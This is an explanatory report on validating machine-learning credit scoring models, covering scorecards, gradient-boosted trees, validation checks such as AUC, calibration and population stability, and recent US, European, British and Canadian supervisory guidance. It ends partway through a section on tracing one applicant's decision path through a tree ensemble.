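# Model validation and decision-path tracing in machine-learning credit models

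## Credit scores, decision trees and the people who review them

Credit scoring estimates how likely a person is to default on a loan, using data about that person. In most consumer lending, a model makes the estimate and a rule turns it into a decision, often while the applicant waits. Banks employ people to check these models before and during use, which the industry calls model validation. For decades, the models were short sums that a reviewer could redo by hand. Many newer models add up the outputs of hundreds or thousands of decision trees, so a reviewer who wants to know why an applicant was refused has to follow that applicant's data through all of them.

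### From an application to a decision

A machine-learning credit model is a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes. FinRegLab's *AI FAQS*, a plain-language guide from a US nonprofit research centre, describes how developers train such a model on old loans that turned out good or bad and then apply it to new applicants. The inputs, or features, include the share of a credit limit in use, the number of missed payments and the age of the oldest account. Most come from credit bureaus, which collect repayment records, and some lenders add transactions from the applicant's bank account. The output is a probability of default.

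Definitions of default vary. In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a FinRegLab study of US credit accounts, Zhao and Cochran (2025) counted a default if, within 12 months of opening the account, the borrower fell 90 days behind or went bankrupt, or the lender wrote off the debt or seized the collateral. In a public data set on home-equity credit lines from the scoring company FICO, a default means falling more than 90 days behind within 24 months. Two models that use different definitions can give the same person different probabilities of default without either being wrong.

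Most credit models do their arithmetic on another scale, the log-odds: the natural logarithm of the probability of default *p* divided by the probability of no default. Writing *z* for the log-odds,

$$z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A log-odds value of −2 gives a default probability of *p* = 1/(1 + e²) = 1/8.39, or about 12%. Adding probabilities can give a total above 100%, but log-odds can take any value, so a model can start from a base value and add or subtract an amount for each fact about the applicant. Adding 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, doubles the odds of default whatever the starting value. From −2, it raises the probability from 12% to about 21%. Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for estimating default risk, calculates the log-odds as the weighted sum *z* = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ, with one weight β for each feature x.

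Each lender sets a cutoff and refuses applicants whose estimated risk is above it. Zhao and Cochran simulated cutoffs of 3% for mainstream lenders, 5% for lenders to slightly riskier customers and 7% for subprime lenders, which correspond to log-odds of −3.48, −2.94 and −2.59. All three would refuse an applicant with an estimated risk of 12%, but only the mainstream lender would refuse one at 4%. Many lenders also use the estimate to set the interest rate and the credit limit.

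### The scorecard

Statistical credit scoring goes back to 1941, when Durand applied discriminant analysis, an early method for separating two groups, to instalment loans. By the 1990s logistic regression had become the industry's default, and it remains the default in regulated retail lending, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026).

Lenders usually write the regression out as a scorecard. The developer cuts each characteristic into bands and gives each band a number of points, and the score is the sum. Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, printed a complete scorecard that they had built on the FICO home-equity data. Three of its characteristics look like this:

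| Characteristic | Band | Points | Borrowers in the band who defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolving credit in use | up to 26.3% | +8 | 35% |
| | 26.3% to 59.4% | −3 | 59% |
| | above 59.4% | −13 | 78% |
| Months since last delinquency | up to 18.1 | −8 | 72% |
| | above 18.1 | +3 | 45% |
| Accounts never delinquent | up to 58.4% | −24 | 90% |
| | 58.4% to 83.2% | −12 | 75% |
| | 83.2% to 95.4% | −4 | 60% |
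| | above 95.4% | +5 | 40% |

Everyone starts from 385 points. Take an invented applicant who uses 65% of the available revolving credit (−13), last fell behind 15 months ago (−8), has a clean record on 90% of accounts (−4) and collects −3 from the rest of the card. The total is 357. Bücker and colleagues scaled the card so that 500 points mean odds of 50 to 1 in favour of repayment, and every 20 points double those odds. This applicant is 143 points short of 500, or 7.15 halvings, so the odds of repayment are 50/2^7.15 = 0.35 and the probability of default is 1/1.35, about 74%. (Defaults make up 52% of this data set. In Zhao and Cochran's sample of ordinary new accounts they make up 2.25%.)

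The points on the card explain the score, because the score is their sum. Heavy use of revolving credit lowered this applicant's score by 21 points compared with the lowest band of use. With light use and an otherwise identical record, the score would be 378 and the probability of default about 58%.

The points come from the weight of evidence, the logarithm of the share of defaulters who fall in a band divided by the share of non-defaulters who do. In the FICO data, roughly 31% of defaulters used more than 59.4% of their revolving credit, against 9% of non-defaulters, which gives that band a weight of evidence of about 1.2. The regression then multiplies each characteristic's weights by a coefficient, and the developer rescales the result into points. The rules of the competition for which FICO had released the data required the default rate to move steadily in one direction with months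 since the last delinquency. The bands an algorithm chose for that characteristic did not meet this requirement, so Bücker and colleagues merged two of them by hand. A reviewer can examine that choice in a chart of default rates and disagree with it.

Bücker and colleagues give three reasons why lenders kept using the logistic scorecard while other fields moved to more complex models. Auditors already know how to read a linear model. Regulators require repeated monitoring, and a scorecard can be monitored one characteristic at a time. And the bank can use the points to explain a refusal to a customer who asks.

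The drawback is that a scorecard is rigid. Heavy use of credit lowers the score by the same 21 points whether the applicant has a spotless twenty-year record or a string of recent missed payments. As *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) explains, the coefficients allow for the other characteristics on the card, but the weight of evidence for a band does not depend on the rest of the applicant's record. Lenders can partly address this through segmentation, which means building separate scorecards for groups such as people with past bankruptcies and people who have never missed a payment. Zhao and Cochran divided their bureau-data scorecard into five segments this way and describe the result as a two-layer model to which machine learning can add further layers.

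### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree is a series of tests on an applicant's data that ends in a leaf, which holds the value the tree returns, such as a probability of default. In an example from FinRegLab's guide, the first test is whether the loan is under $100,000. If it is, an applicant with fewer than five credit cards counts as low risk and anyone else as high risk. For a larger loan, the cutoff is three cards. An applicant with four cards therefore lands in a low-risk leaf when asking for $50,000 and in a high-risk leaf when asking for $150,000. An ordinary scorecard that assigns points separately for loan size and number of cards cannot treat four cards as favorable in one case and unfavorable in the other, unless the developer thinks of the combination beforehand.

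A single tree tends to be crude, so developers combine many into a tree ensemble. In a random forest, they train each tree on a random sample of past borrowers, with a random subset of features available at each test, and average the outputs so that the errors of individual trees partly cancel.

Gradient boosting builds its trees one after another. Training starts from one base value for everybody, usually the log-odds of the default rate in the training data. The algorithm compares each past borrower's estimated probability with what actually happened, grows a small tree that groups borrowers whose errors run in the same direction, and attaches a correction to every leaf. Then it updates the estimates and repeats. XGBoost, a widely used implementation, sets the correction in a leaf at

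$$w = \eta\,\frac{\sum_i (y_i - p_i)}{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + \lambda}$$

The sums run over the borrowers in the leaf, *yᵢ* is 1 for a borrower who defaulted and 0 for one who did not, and *pᵢ* is the current estimate. The learning rate η keeps each step small, and λ shrinks corrections that rest on little evidence. Suppose a leaf holds 200 borrowers, each with an estimated default probability of 10%. The estimates imply 20 defaults, but 30 borrowers defaulted. With η = 0.1 and λ = 2, the correction is 0.1 × 10/(18 + 2) = 0.05, which is added to the log-odds of default for any borrower who lands in that leaf.

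To score a new applicant, the model adds the base value *b* and one leaf value from each of its *M* trees:

$$F(x) = b + \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m(x), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-F(x)}}$$

Here *w_m(x)* is the value in the leaf that applicant *x* reaches in tree *m*. A boosted model therefore adds up terms, as a scorecard does, but its terms are harder to review. Each line on a scorecard depends on one characteristic, whereas a leaf value depends on a sequence of tests (the applicant's decision path through that tree) that may involve several. The XGBoost model that Zhao and Cochran trained on bureau data has 1,414 trees with up to seven tests per path, so one score can involve close to 9,900 tests. The most common summary of such a model is gain, which measures how much each feature improved the fit during training, as *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) explains. Gain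 describes the model as a whole, so it does not explain why a particular applicant was refused.

### How much accuracy the trees buy

Lenders accept this because tree ensembles often rank borrowers by risk more accurately. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

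Zhao and Cochran's comparison is close to what a lender would do. They used 424,546 accounts that consumers opened between April 2018 and March 2019 and set aside about a quarter for testing. With bureau data alone, the segmented logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.8653 and XGBoost 0.8831. At a 3% cutoff, XGBoost raised the approval rate by 2.5 percentage points from 65.18% and approved at least 9% fewer people who later defaulted. At higher cutoffs, its advantage in approvals shrank or reversed, but it screened out even more defaulters.

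That margin may be smaller in practice. The test accounts came from months interleaved with the training months, so neither model was tested under changed economic conditions. The data also exclude people whom every lender had refused. Zhao and Cochran let XGBoost use as many variables as it could, which banks often do not allow.

The size of the gain varies considerably in other studies. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compares 33 methods on 14 default data sets. Logistic regression averaged an AUC of 0.715, XGBoost 0.725, random forests 0.739 and CatBoost, another boosting program, 0.750. The top score, 0.764, went to TabPFN-3, a neural network that its developers pretrain on large numbers of tables and that has no trees to trace. Baesens and colleagues also removed defaulters from six of the data sets until only 0.25% of borrowers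 defaulted. CatBoost's AUC fell from 0.770 at a 15% default rate to 0.683, while logistic regression's fell from 0.716 to 0.689. The researchers did not tune the models in that experiment, so a careful developer might do better, but the result is a warning for lenders whose customers rarely default.

A model that ranks borrowers better can still misestimate their probability of default, and a lender using a 3% cutoff needs those estimates to be about right. CatBoost overstated average default rates by 1.27 percentage points across the 14 data sets, while logistic regression was off by 0.08 points. Developers can correct such errors with a separate calibration step.

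Better data sometimes accounts for gains that people credit to the algorithm. In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), XGBoost scored 0.8940 and plain logistic regression 0.8902, but a logistic model using daily credit behaviour scored 0.8996, statistically indistinguishable from XGBoost. With only month-end data, the same kind of model did no better than the plain regression. Bücker and colleagues similarly found that their best model on the FICO data was a logistic regression with smooth curves in place of bands. They attributed the scorecard's good performance to the simple data and careful manual preparation.

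For a lender with a large dataset and hundreds of variables, it seems reasonable to expect a machine-learning model to improve AUC by one or two hundredths over a good scorecard, which is worth substantial money at that scale. A small lender with tidy data might gain nothing. Either way, the lender should have to show how the two compare on its own borrowers before anyone accepts a model that is harder to check.

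### Who needs the explanation

*Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, defines explainability as the extent to which people can explain a model's output to a human. The definition does not specify which human. Bücker and colleagues started from that question in their 2020 framework, TAX4CS, named for transparency, auditability and explainability in credit scoring. The lender lists the people with a stake in the model, identifies the stage of the model's life at which each is involved, writes down what each needs, and only then picks methods. The methods form a pyramid, with one side for the model as a whole and the other for a single application. On both sides, the user first looks at how well the model predicts, then at which features drove the result, and finally at what would happen if a feature changed.

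The ordering is still sound, but the methods are more dated, because Bücker and colleagues deliberately kept to ones that treat every model as a black box and so work on any of them. That suits a comparison of a scorecard with a support vector machine, but it ignores the structure of a tree ensemble, which anyone with the model file can inspect to find the leaf an applicant reached in each tree.

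The rest of this report focuses on five readers. One is the developer, who has to decide whether a pattern is real and whether to keep a feature, constrain it or retrain the model. In the FICO study, a boosted model's response to one important feature, an external risk rating, changed direction at the extremes. The model had either found something other models missed or fitted noise from a few unusual borrowers, and only further investigation by the developer could show which.

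The validation team works independently of the developers and decides whether the lender may use the model, for which applicants and within what limits. Bücker and colleagues describe an error this team should catch. If a bank has usually asked for a second debtor when the first looked weak, its records will show more defaults on loans with two debtors. A model trained on those records will wrongly raise an applicant's score when the second debtor drops out, even though the statistics are sound. US regulators revised their expectations for validation in April 2026, in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

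Internal auditors judge whether the lender's controls work, including the validation. They mostly need records of who approved the model, what the validators objected to, and whether anyone fixed it. Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* summarizes supervisors' standards in several countries, which treat validation and internal audit as separate items. The outside examiner, who works for the supervisor, sees only what the lender can produce and has to decide whether that evidence is good enough or whether to demand changes. "Auditor" here covers validators, internal auditors and examiners, since all of them check somebody else's work.

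The refused applicant has the least information about the decision and the most personal stake in it. US law entitles the applicant to the principal reasons for the refusal, which lenders give in an adverse action notice. With those reasons, the applicant can dispute a mistake in the credit record, pay down a balance before trying again, or go to a lender with a different cutoff. A chart of how the model behaves across 400,000 borrowers is what a validator wants, but it doesn't help the applicant do any of these things.

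## What a validation team checks in a credit model

A validation team mostly compares the model's estimates with information from outside the model, such as subsequent defaults, results for a later year's borrowers or a simple scorecard, and investigates any gap larger than a limit it set beforehand. The order of the checks matters because an error missed in an early check can invalidate later results. For example, a high AUC is meaningless if one of the inputs is a field that the collections department fills in after a missed payment.

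Only some checks need an explanation of the model. A whole-model explanation describes the model's behaviour across many applicants, while a single-decision explanation accounts for one person's estimate. A bank can have a good explanation of one kind and no usable explanation of the other.

### Purpose, default and data

The validation team first compares the model's documented purpose with the business's intended use and records any use outside that purpose as a finding. In its 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve warns that even a sound and accurate model carries high risk if a bank misapplies it. For example, developers train a model for approving new credit cards on applicants, so it may perform poorly if the bank later uses it to raise limits for people who have been customers for ten years.

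Next, the team takes a sample of old accounts, works out from the raw repayment records which ones defaulted, and compares the results with the labels in the training data. An account that the lender sold to a debt collector after 80 days may appear as closed, and so count as repaid. Developers also sometimes leave out borrowers who fell a month or two behind and then recovered, since they are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Leaving them out raises the measured accuracy, but the lender will still get applications from such people. Checking the purpose and the label requires clear documentation, but not an explanation of how the model works.

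Refused applicants are a harder problem, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid. Suppose 1,000 applicants look alike on the recorded data, and loan officers approve 200 of them based on their own reading of the files. Ten of the 200 (5%) default. A model trained on approved loans will predict a default rate of about 5% for the whole group. If 12% of the 800 refused applicants would have defaulted, the group's true rate is (10 + 96)/1,000, or 10.6%. A lender that starts approving all such applicants automatically will see about twice the defaults it planned for.

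Developers can fill the gap in several ways, known in the industry as reject inference. They can give extra weight to approved borrowers who resemble the refused ones, but that assumes the two groups default at the same rate, and in the example they don't. They can look up how refused applicants repaid other lenders, but this leaves out everyone who found no loan elsewhere. The lender can also approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and track whether they repay, which costs money but gives the most convincing evidence of the three. The validation team compares the approved borrowers in the training data with everyone who applies. It raises a finding when the lender plans to score a group in which it has approved almost nobody and the developers have not stated how they estimated that group's risk.

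The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, asks for a similar comparison. In its guide to internal models, the ECB (2025) expects validators to check that the data represent the bank's actual borrowers, and to look at lending standards and economic conditions as well as borrower characteristics.

The remaining data check is when each field gets its value. Any field that the lender fills in or updates after the decision is a finding, a problem developers call leakage. The surest test is to rebuild the inputs for a few hundred old applications as they stood on the day of application and compare them with the training table. A whole-model explanation can help identify suspect fields, since a strong leak usually ranks near the top for feature importance. If the number of calls to customer service outranks payment history, for example, the team should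 check when the bank counts the calls. A weak leak will not stand out in the ranking, so the team still needs to check the dates.

### Model design

The team then questions the developers' training choices, such as the number of trees, their depth, the learning rate and the list of features. The ECB expects validators to assess whether a machine-learning model's complexity is justified and how much its results depend on those settings and on chance.

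Training usually involves random sampling, so chance can affect a model's decisions. A reviewer can retrain the model ten times with different random starting numbers, score the same applicants with each version and count how many fall above the cutoff in some versions and below it in others. The AUC may hardly change even if 3% of applicants get a different decision depending on the version. Those applicants are close to the cutoff. There is no agreed limit on how large this share can be.

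Each feature must also be justified. The ECB considers that a longer list of features requires more justification, and it expects banks to ask people from the lending business whether the features make economic sense. This check uses a whole-model explanation to identify features that hardly affect any estimate, since these don't need a long defence.

### Ranking power

Reports on ranking power quote AUC or one of two relatives. The Gini coefficient is AUC on a scale where random guessing scores 0:

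$$\text{Gini} = 2 \times \text{AUC} - 1$$

Zhao and Cochran's AUCs of 0.8653 and 0.8831 become Ginis of 0.731 and 0.766. The gap looks twice as large, so a reader has to know which measure a report uses. (Tree software also uses the name Gini for a rule that chooses splits. It is a different quantity.)

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, or KS, is the widest gap between defaulters and non-defaulters at any single score:

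$$\text{KS} = \max_s \left| F_D(s) - F_N(s) \right|$$

*F_D(s)* is the share of defaulters whose estimated risk is at or below *s*, and *F_N(s)* is the same share for non-defaulters. For example, revolving credit use in the FICO home-equity data can serve as a one-feature score. The default rates printed on the scorecard imply that about 31% of defaulters and 62% of non-defaulters used no more than 26.3% of their revolving credit. This gap of 0.31 is wider than the gap at the scorecard's other boundary. KS describes the model at only one point on the scale, which may be far from the lender's cutoff.

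The team compares these numbers with the bank's minimum, the developers' own results and the results of the model now in use. The ECB wants the analysis for the whole model and, where relevant, for separate segments and individual features. A shortfall is a finding if it is larger than chance would produce. With 100 defaults in the test data, an AUC near 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.02, which is more than the gap between Zhao and Cochran's two models. Testing both models on the same borrowers reduces the uncertainty about the difference, but a small lender may still be unable to tell which is better.

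None of these checks requires any explanation of the model. Ranking measures use only estimates and outcomes, so a reviewer can calculate them without knowing what type of model produced the estimates.

### Calibration

A calibration check compares estimated default rates with actual ones in each risk band. For example, if a model estimates a default rate close to 3% for each of 2,000 borrowers, about 60 should default. If 80 do, the actual rate is 4%. If borrowers defaulted independently, the standard deviation would be √(2,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 7.6 defaults, and an excess of 20 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. But a recession hits many borrowers at once, so reviewers usually want to see the same error in more than one year before they attribute it to the model.

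AUC does not detect calibration errors that leave the ranking of applicants unchanged. For example, adding 0.3 to every applicant's log-odds raises an estimate of 3% to 4% but does not change the order of applicants. An error that is about the same for all applicants is therefore easy to correct. It is more serious if the model overstates risk for one group and understates it for another, because the lender then refuses good customers and accepts bad ones in their place.

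The ECB points to a mistake that produces this second pattern. Banks often train a model and set the default probability for each risk grade on the same borrowers. A flexible model fits the borrowers it was trained on more closely than new ones, so the default probabilities come out too low for safe grades and too high for risky ones. Banks can avoid this by calibrating on borrowers kept out of training. Calibration needs no explanation method either, although a reviewer who finds a badly calibrated group will want one to learn which feature is responsible.

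### Testing on a later period

A random test sample shares its economic conditions with the training data, so the team also runs an out-of-time test on borrowers who opened their accounts later. It compares the model's ranking and calibration on these borrowers with the results on the random sample, and reports a clear drop in either as a finding. Zhao and Cochran's study had no out-of-time test, so a bank validator would have asked for one.

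Loan outcomes take a long time to observe. With a 12-month definition of default, the newest accounts that a reviewer can test in December 2026 are those opened in December 2025, and the training data must be older still. When a model goes live, its training data therefore usually excludes at least the latest year of lending. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises British banks, asks in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) for tests on past data from a variety of economic conditions and on plausible future scenarios. The scenarios are meant to find the range of inputs within which the bank can expect the model to perform acceptably.

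When a model's performance drops, comparing whole-model explanations from each period can help find the cause. If income contributed strongly in the older data and hardly at all in the newer, the reviewer can start by investigating income. The ECB expects banks to use explanation tools to find out why a model's performance has deteriorated or why its estimates differ from observed defaults.

### The behaviour of each feature

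For each feature, the team checks whether the direction of its effect in the model matches what lending experience suggests. For example, more missed payments should not lower an applicant's estimated risk. A reviewer can read the direction off a scorecard's points, but has to run an experiment to find it in a tree ensemble. The analyst takes a few thousand real applicants, sets one feature to the same value for all of them, scores them, averages the results, and repeats this for the next value. The line through the averages is called a partial dependence curve, a type of whole-model explanation.

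An average effect can hide errors for individual applicants. Suppose that moving from light to heavy credit use adds 0.4 to the log-odds of default for half the applicants and subtracts 0.2 for the other half. The average rises by 0.1, so the curve of average effects looks correct, but half the applicants could lower their predicted risk by running up debt. To catch this, the reviewer changes the feature for one applicant at a time, scores each of them again and counts how many scores move the wrong way. The count comes directly from the model, takes little computing time and seems a better basis for approving the model than any curve.

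Some combinations of features in these experiments are impossible. Setting the age of the oldest account to 25 years for everyone produces 22-year-old applicants with 25-year-old accounts, and the model's estimates for them are meaningless. To avoid this, reviewers vary features only within the range found among similar applicants.

When a feature moves predicted risk in an unexpected direction, the team should investigate, but the model is not always wrong. For example, people who use none of their available credit can be riskier than light users because they have no recent repayments on record. The developer should be able to explain the pattern and show that it holds in data the model has not seen. If the developer cannot do both, the team can require them to retrain the model without the feature or with its direction constrained.

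The team also checks what drove the model's estimates for individual applicants, usually a few from each risk band and several close to the cutoff. An experienced underwriter will quickly notice if a clean twenty-year credit record is counting against someone.

### A simpler model for comparison

The team or the developers also build a challenger model (an alternative model for the same task), usually a logistic scorecard, and compare the two on the same applicants, data and later period. They may find that the complex model's advantage is too small to justify the extra difficulty of checking it. The ECB expects banks to avoid unnecessary complexity and to weigh complexity against the gain in performance. The Bank of England asks for comparisons with challenger models wherever practicable. Neither supervisor specifies how large the gain must be.

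The comparison model has to be a strong one, such as a segmented scorecard, because almost any model will outperform a hastily built scorecard.

The applicants on whom the two models disagree deserve a closer look. If the tree ensemble would approve 400 people whom the scorecard would refuse, and refuse 350 whom the scorecard would approve, those 750 people account for the entire difference in decisions. The team can check how many of them later defaulted, at least among those a lender gave credit, and read explanations of individual decisions for a sample. If most of the newly approved applicants were approved because of one odd feature, knowing that is more useful to the reviewer than another decimal place of AUC.

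### Implementation

The validation team checks that the live system runs the model the bank approved, because a bank can run a different one by accident. The team feeds the same applications to the live system and to its own independent copy of the model, and compares the scores. The scores should match to within rounding, and any larger difference is a finding even if it affects only a few applicants.

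Missing values cause many differences between training and live scoring. An applicant who has never missed a payment has no value for "months since last delinquency". In training, XGBoost learns which branch applicants with a missing value should take at each test. If the live system replaces the blank with a zero, this applicant goes down the branch for people who fell behind this month, and the lender may refuse someone with a perfect record. Average accuracy would barely change, because a model can still rank most applicants well with one corrupted input.

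The ECB wants validators to confirm that the live system reproduces the documented model exactly. When the two give an applicant different scores, the reviewer traces the decision paths and compares the leaves the applicant reached in each tree. The first tree with different leaves usually leads to the faulty input. A chart of feature importance doesn't help with this. The cutoff and any extra refusal rules need the same test, since errors there can also cause applicants to be wrongly refused.

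### Monitoring and limits

After launch, the team has to wait a year or so for defaults but can see at once whether the applicants have changed. The usual measure is the population stability index, or PSI. The reviewer sorts applicants into bands by score and compares the share expected in each band, *eᵢ*, which normally comes from the development data, with the actual share now, *aᵢ*:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

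Suppose the bank expected 50% of applicants in the low-risk band, 30% in the middle and 20% in the high-risk band, and now finds 40%, 30% and 30%.

| Band | Expected | Actual | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

By a common industry convention, a population stability index below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 calls for a look, and anything above 0.25 calls for action. If the shares of applicants in the low-, middle- and high-risk bands move from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30, the index is 0.063, which would pass. But if the lender refuses everyone in the high-risk band, its refusals have gone up by half, from 20% to 30% of applicants. The index would be the same if the shares had moved the other way and the applicants had become safer. With ten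 bands and only 100 new applicants, the index averages about 0.09 even when the applicant population hasn't changed. A team that uses these limits should also look at the shares themselves.

Teams calculate the same index for each feature, which often shows where a shift in scores came from. A feature can also keep the same distribution while its meaning changes, for instance if a government scheme lets borrowers postpone payments and a clean recent record no longer indicates financial health. PSI will then be close to zero, and the problem will show up only in defaults. Teams therefore repeat the ranking and calibration checks as outcomes come in. They also count overrides, cases where staff set aside the model's result. The ECB requires numerical limits for overrides, calibration, ranking and stability, and treats frequent overrides of a machine-learning model as a strong reason to question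 its design. It expects validation every year, with a full review of important models at least every three years.

Whole-model explanations are useful when monitoring detects a shift, because they show which features transmit it to the score. Single-decision explanations help staff who are considering an override.

The last item is a written list of the model's limits. It states which applicants, products and loan sizes the tests covered, what is missing from the data, and what the bank will do if performance falls below the minimum. The team compares this list with actual use and reports any use outside it as a finding. The list should also cover the explanation tools. The ECB asks banks to document the weaknesses of those tools, especially where the tool is itself a model. Canada's federal bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), accepts that a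 bank may approve a model with known weaknesses. Under its *Guideline E-23*, the bank then needs either measures that compensate for the weakness or a justification from the people responsible.

### The US guidance of April 2026

For fifteen years, American banks organized these checks around SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in 2011. On 17 April 2026, those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC at the same time withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, the only document on its list of withdrawals specifically about credit scoring.

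SR 26-2 keeps the three components of validation from 2011:

- **Conceptual soundness** covers the model's design, assumptions and data, and the developers' own tests.
- **Outcomes analysis** compares the model's outputs with what happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring** follows performance as products, customers and markets change.

Most of the checks above fall under one of these headings, though implementation fits least well. The 2011 text discussed verifying computer code, and Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists that among the topics the agencies dropped, along with the detailed passages on overrides and benchmarking.

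The Federal Reserve mentions interpretability in one sentence of its guidance, on conceptual soundness. Where a review of a model's theory is not practical, it suggests "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" as assessments that may be more practical. This suits tree ensembles, which have no theory to review beyond the way the algorithm builds them. But because the two are offered as alternatives, a bank could follow the guidance by comparing its model with a scorecard, without examining why the model produces its estimates. The agencies also do not distinguish between explaining the whole model and explaining one decision. In the United States, the duty to explain individual refusals comes from the law on adverse action notices.

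The agencies also keep the idea of effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the expertise to judge the model, the independence to be objective and the standing in the bank to get it changed. SR 11-7 described these conditions as competence, incentives and influence. The Federal Reserve expects internal auditors to judge whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow its policies, but generally not to repeat the validation.

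The guidance has a narrower scope than before. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although smaller banks with many or complex models may need it too. Orrick contrasts this with an earlier threshold of $1 billion, but Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy, notes that SR 11-7 itself contained no threshold. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. It still covers other AI models, including the random forests and boosted trees that lenders use.

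Under the most debated sentence in SR 26-2, the guidance sets no enforceable standards and non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The FDIC's letter to banks, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), adds the word "alone": non-compliance alone will not lead to criticism. The FDIC's version is more exact, because a footnote in SR 26-2 preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

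Many people in the industry read this as a loosening. The law firm Davis Polk calls it a deliberate departure from examiners' past practice of treating the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law. Orrick observes that the agencies now put less weight on validators' independence because they hold that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour, not on organizational structure. The president of the American Bankers Association thanked the agencies for updates he called necessary and practical (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

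The other reading is that responsibility has moved to the banks. American Banker argues that the agencies have left bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. With fewer prescribed tests, a bank has to choose its own and defend that choice if something goes wrong, and the agencies can still punish unsafe practices.

Both readings fit the text, and which matters more will depend on how examiners behave. The change probably weakens a bank's validation team a little. A validator who wanted to delay a profitable model could once cite a detailed list of tests in a federal document, but now has to win the argument on the merits. The agencies said in April that they planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, so the guidance may change again.

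### What European, British and Canadian supervisors ask

Supervisors elsewhere have written more about explanation, and they disagree about how much to ask for.

| | US agencies | ECB | Bank of England (PRA) | OSFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | April 2026 | July 2025 | May 2024 | May 2027 |
| Main scope | Banks above $30 billion | Models used to calculate capital | Banks with approval to use such models | All federally regulated financial institutions |
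| Whole-model explanation | One option among several | Each feature's contribution and its relation to the output | A factor in rating the model's complexity | A level that the bank sets according to use and impact |
| Single-decision explanation | Not mentioned | Contribution of the key features to each prediction | No separate request | Outputs must be "appropriately explainable" |
| Review of the explanation tools | Not mentioned | At least yearly | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

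The ECB goes furthest in asking banks to explain their models. EU law requires the risk estimates used to calculate a bank's capital requirements to be plausible and intuitive, and the ECB reasons that a machine-learning model may fail this test unless the bank has tools to explain it. The ECB says explanations should be robust, accurate and actionable, meaning that the reader could act on them, for example by overriding a rating. The level of detail should suit the reader. Validators should check at least once a year whether the explanation tools are still suitable.

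The ECB's guide covers only models for calculating capital, though it also affects lending decisions because banks must use those models' ratings in approving credit. It does not count logistic regression as machine learning, so a bank that keeps its logistic-regression scorecard can avoid the machine-learning section. Banks that do use machine learning have a strong reason to meet the guide's expectations, because they need the ECB's permission before using a capital model. According to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026), the June 2026 revision removed material on an unrelated topic and left the machine-learning expectations in place.

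The Bank of England uses explanation mainly to decide how closely a bank should examine a model. It defines interpretability as how easily someone can predict what a model will do, and explainability as how far people can understand its workings in non-technical terms. A bank may consider both when it rates a model's complexity. A model that is harder to explain may therefore get a higher rating, which brings more frequent and thorough validation, but the explanation does not have to meet a fixed standard. The PRA also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex decision rules that have a large effect on the business, even if the rules do not count as models. SR 26-2 does not cover such rules. For a lender whose refusals depend on a cutoff and a dozen policy rules as well as a score, the British approach covers more of the lending decision.

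OSFI's *Guideline E-23* addresses explanation at each stage of a model's life. The bank considers how much explanation a model needs when first proposing it, sets requirements during development according to the model's purpose and possible effect on customers, has independent reviewers confirm that the outputs meet them, and arranges before launch for explanations to reach the people who need them. OSFI notes in the accompanying letter that it added much of this after institutions asked for more guidance on explanation. The guideline does not name any method or separate explaining a model from explaining a decision, so a Canadian bank will have to decide for itself what "appropriately explainable" means for a refused applicant. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and sets no minimum size for institutions, though smaller ones may apply it in proportion to their risks.

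## Tracing one applicant through the model

A reviewer can find out how a tree ensemble reached its estimate for one applicant by following that person's data through every tree and recording each test along the way. This requires no sampling or approximation, because the model file contains every test and leaf value. A correct trace adds up to the model's output, apart from rounding in the last digits.

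### The tracing algorithm

Software stores a tree as a numbered list of nodes, each either a test or a leaf. In scikit-learn, a Python library often used to train random forests, a tree consists of parallel arrays. As *Understanding the decision tree structure* in its documentation explains, one array holds the feature that each node tests, another holds the threshold, and two more hold the numbers of the left and right child nodes. Node 0 is the root, where every applicant starts. A left or right entry of −1 marks a leaf.

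The trace then goes like this:

1. Start at the root of the first tree.
2. Read the feature and threshold at the current node, and look up the applicant's value for that feature.
3. Go left if the value is at or below the threshold, and right if it is above.
4. Record the tree, the node, the feature, the applicant's value, the threshold and the direction.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the current node is a leaf, then record the leaf's number and value.
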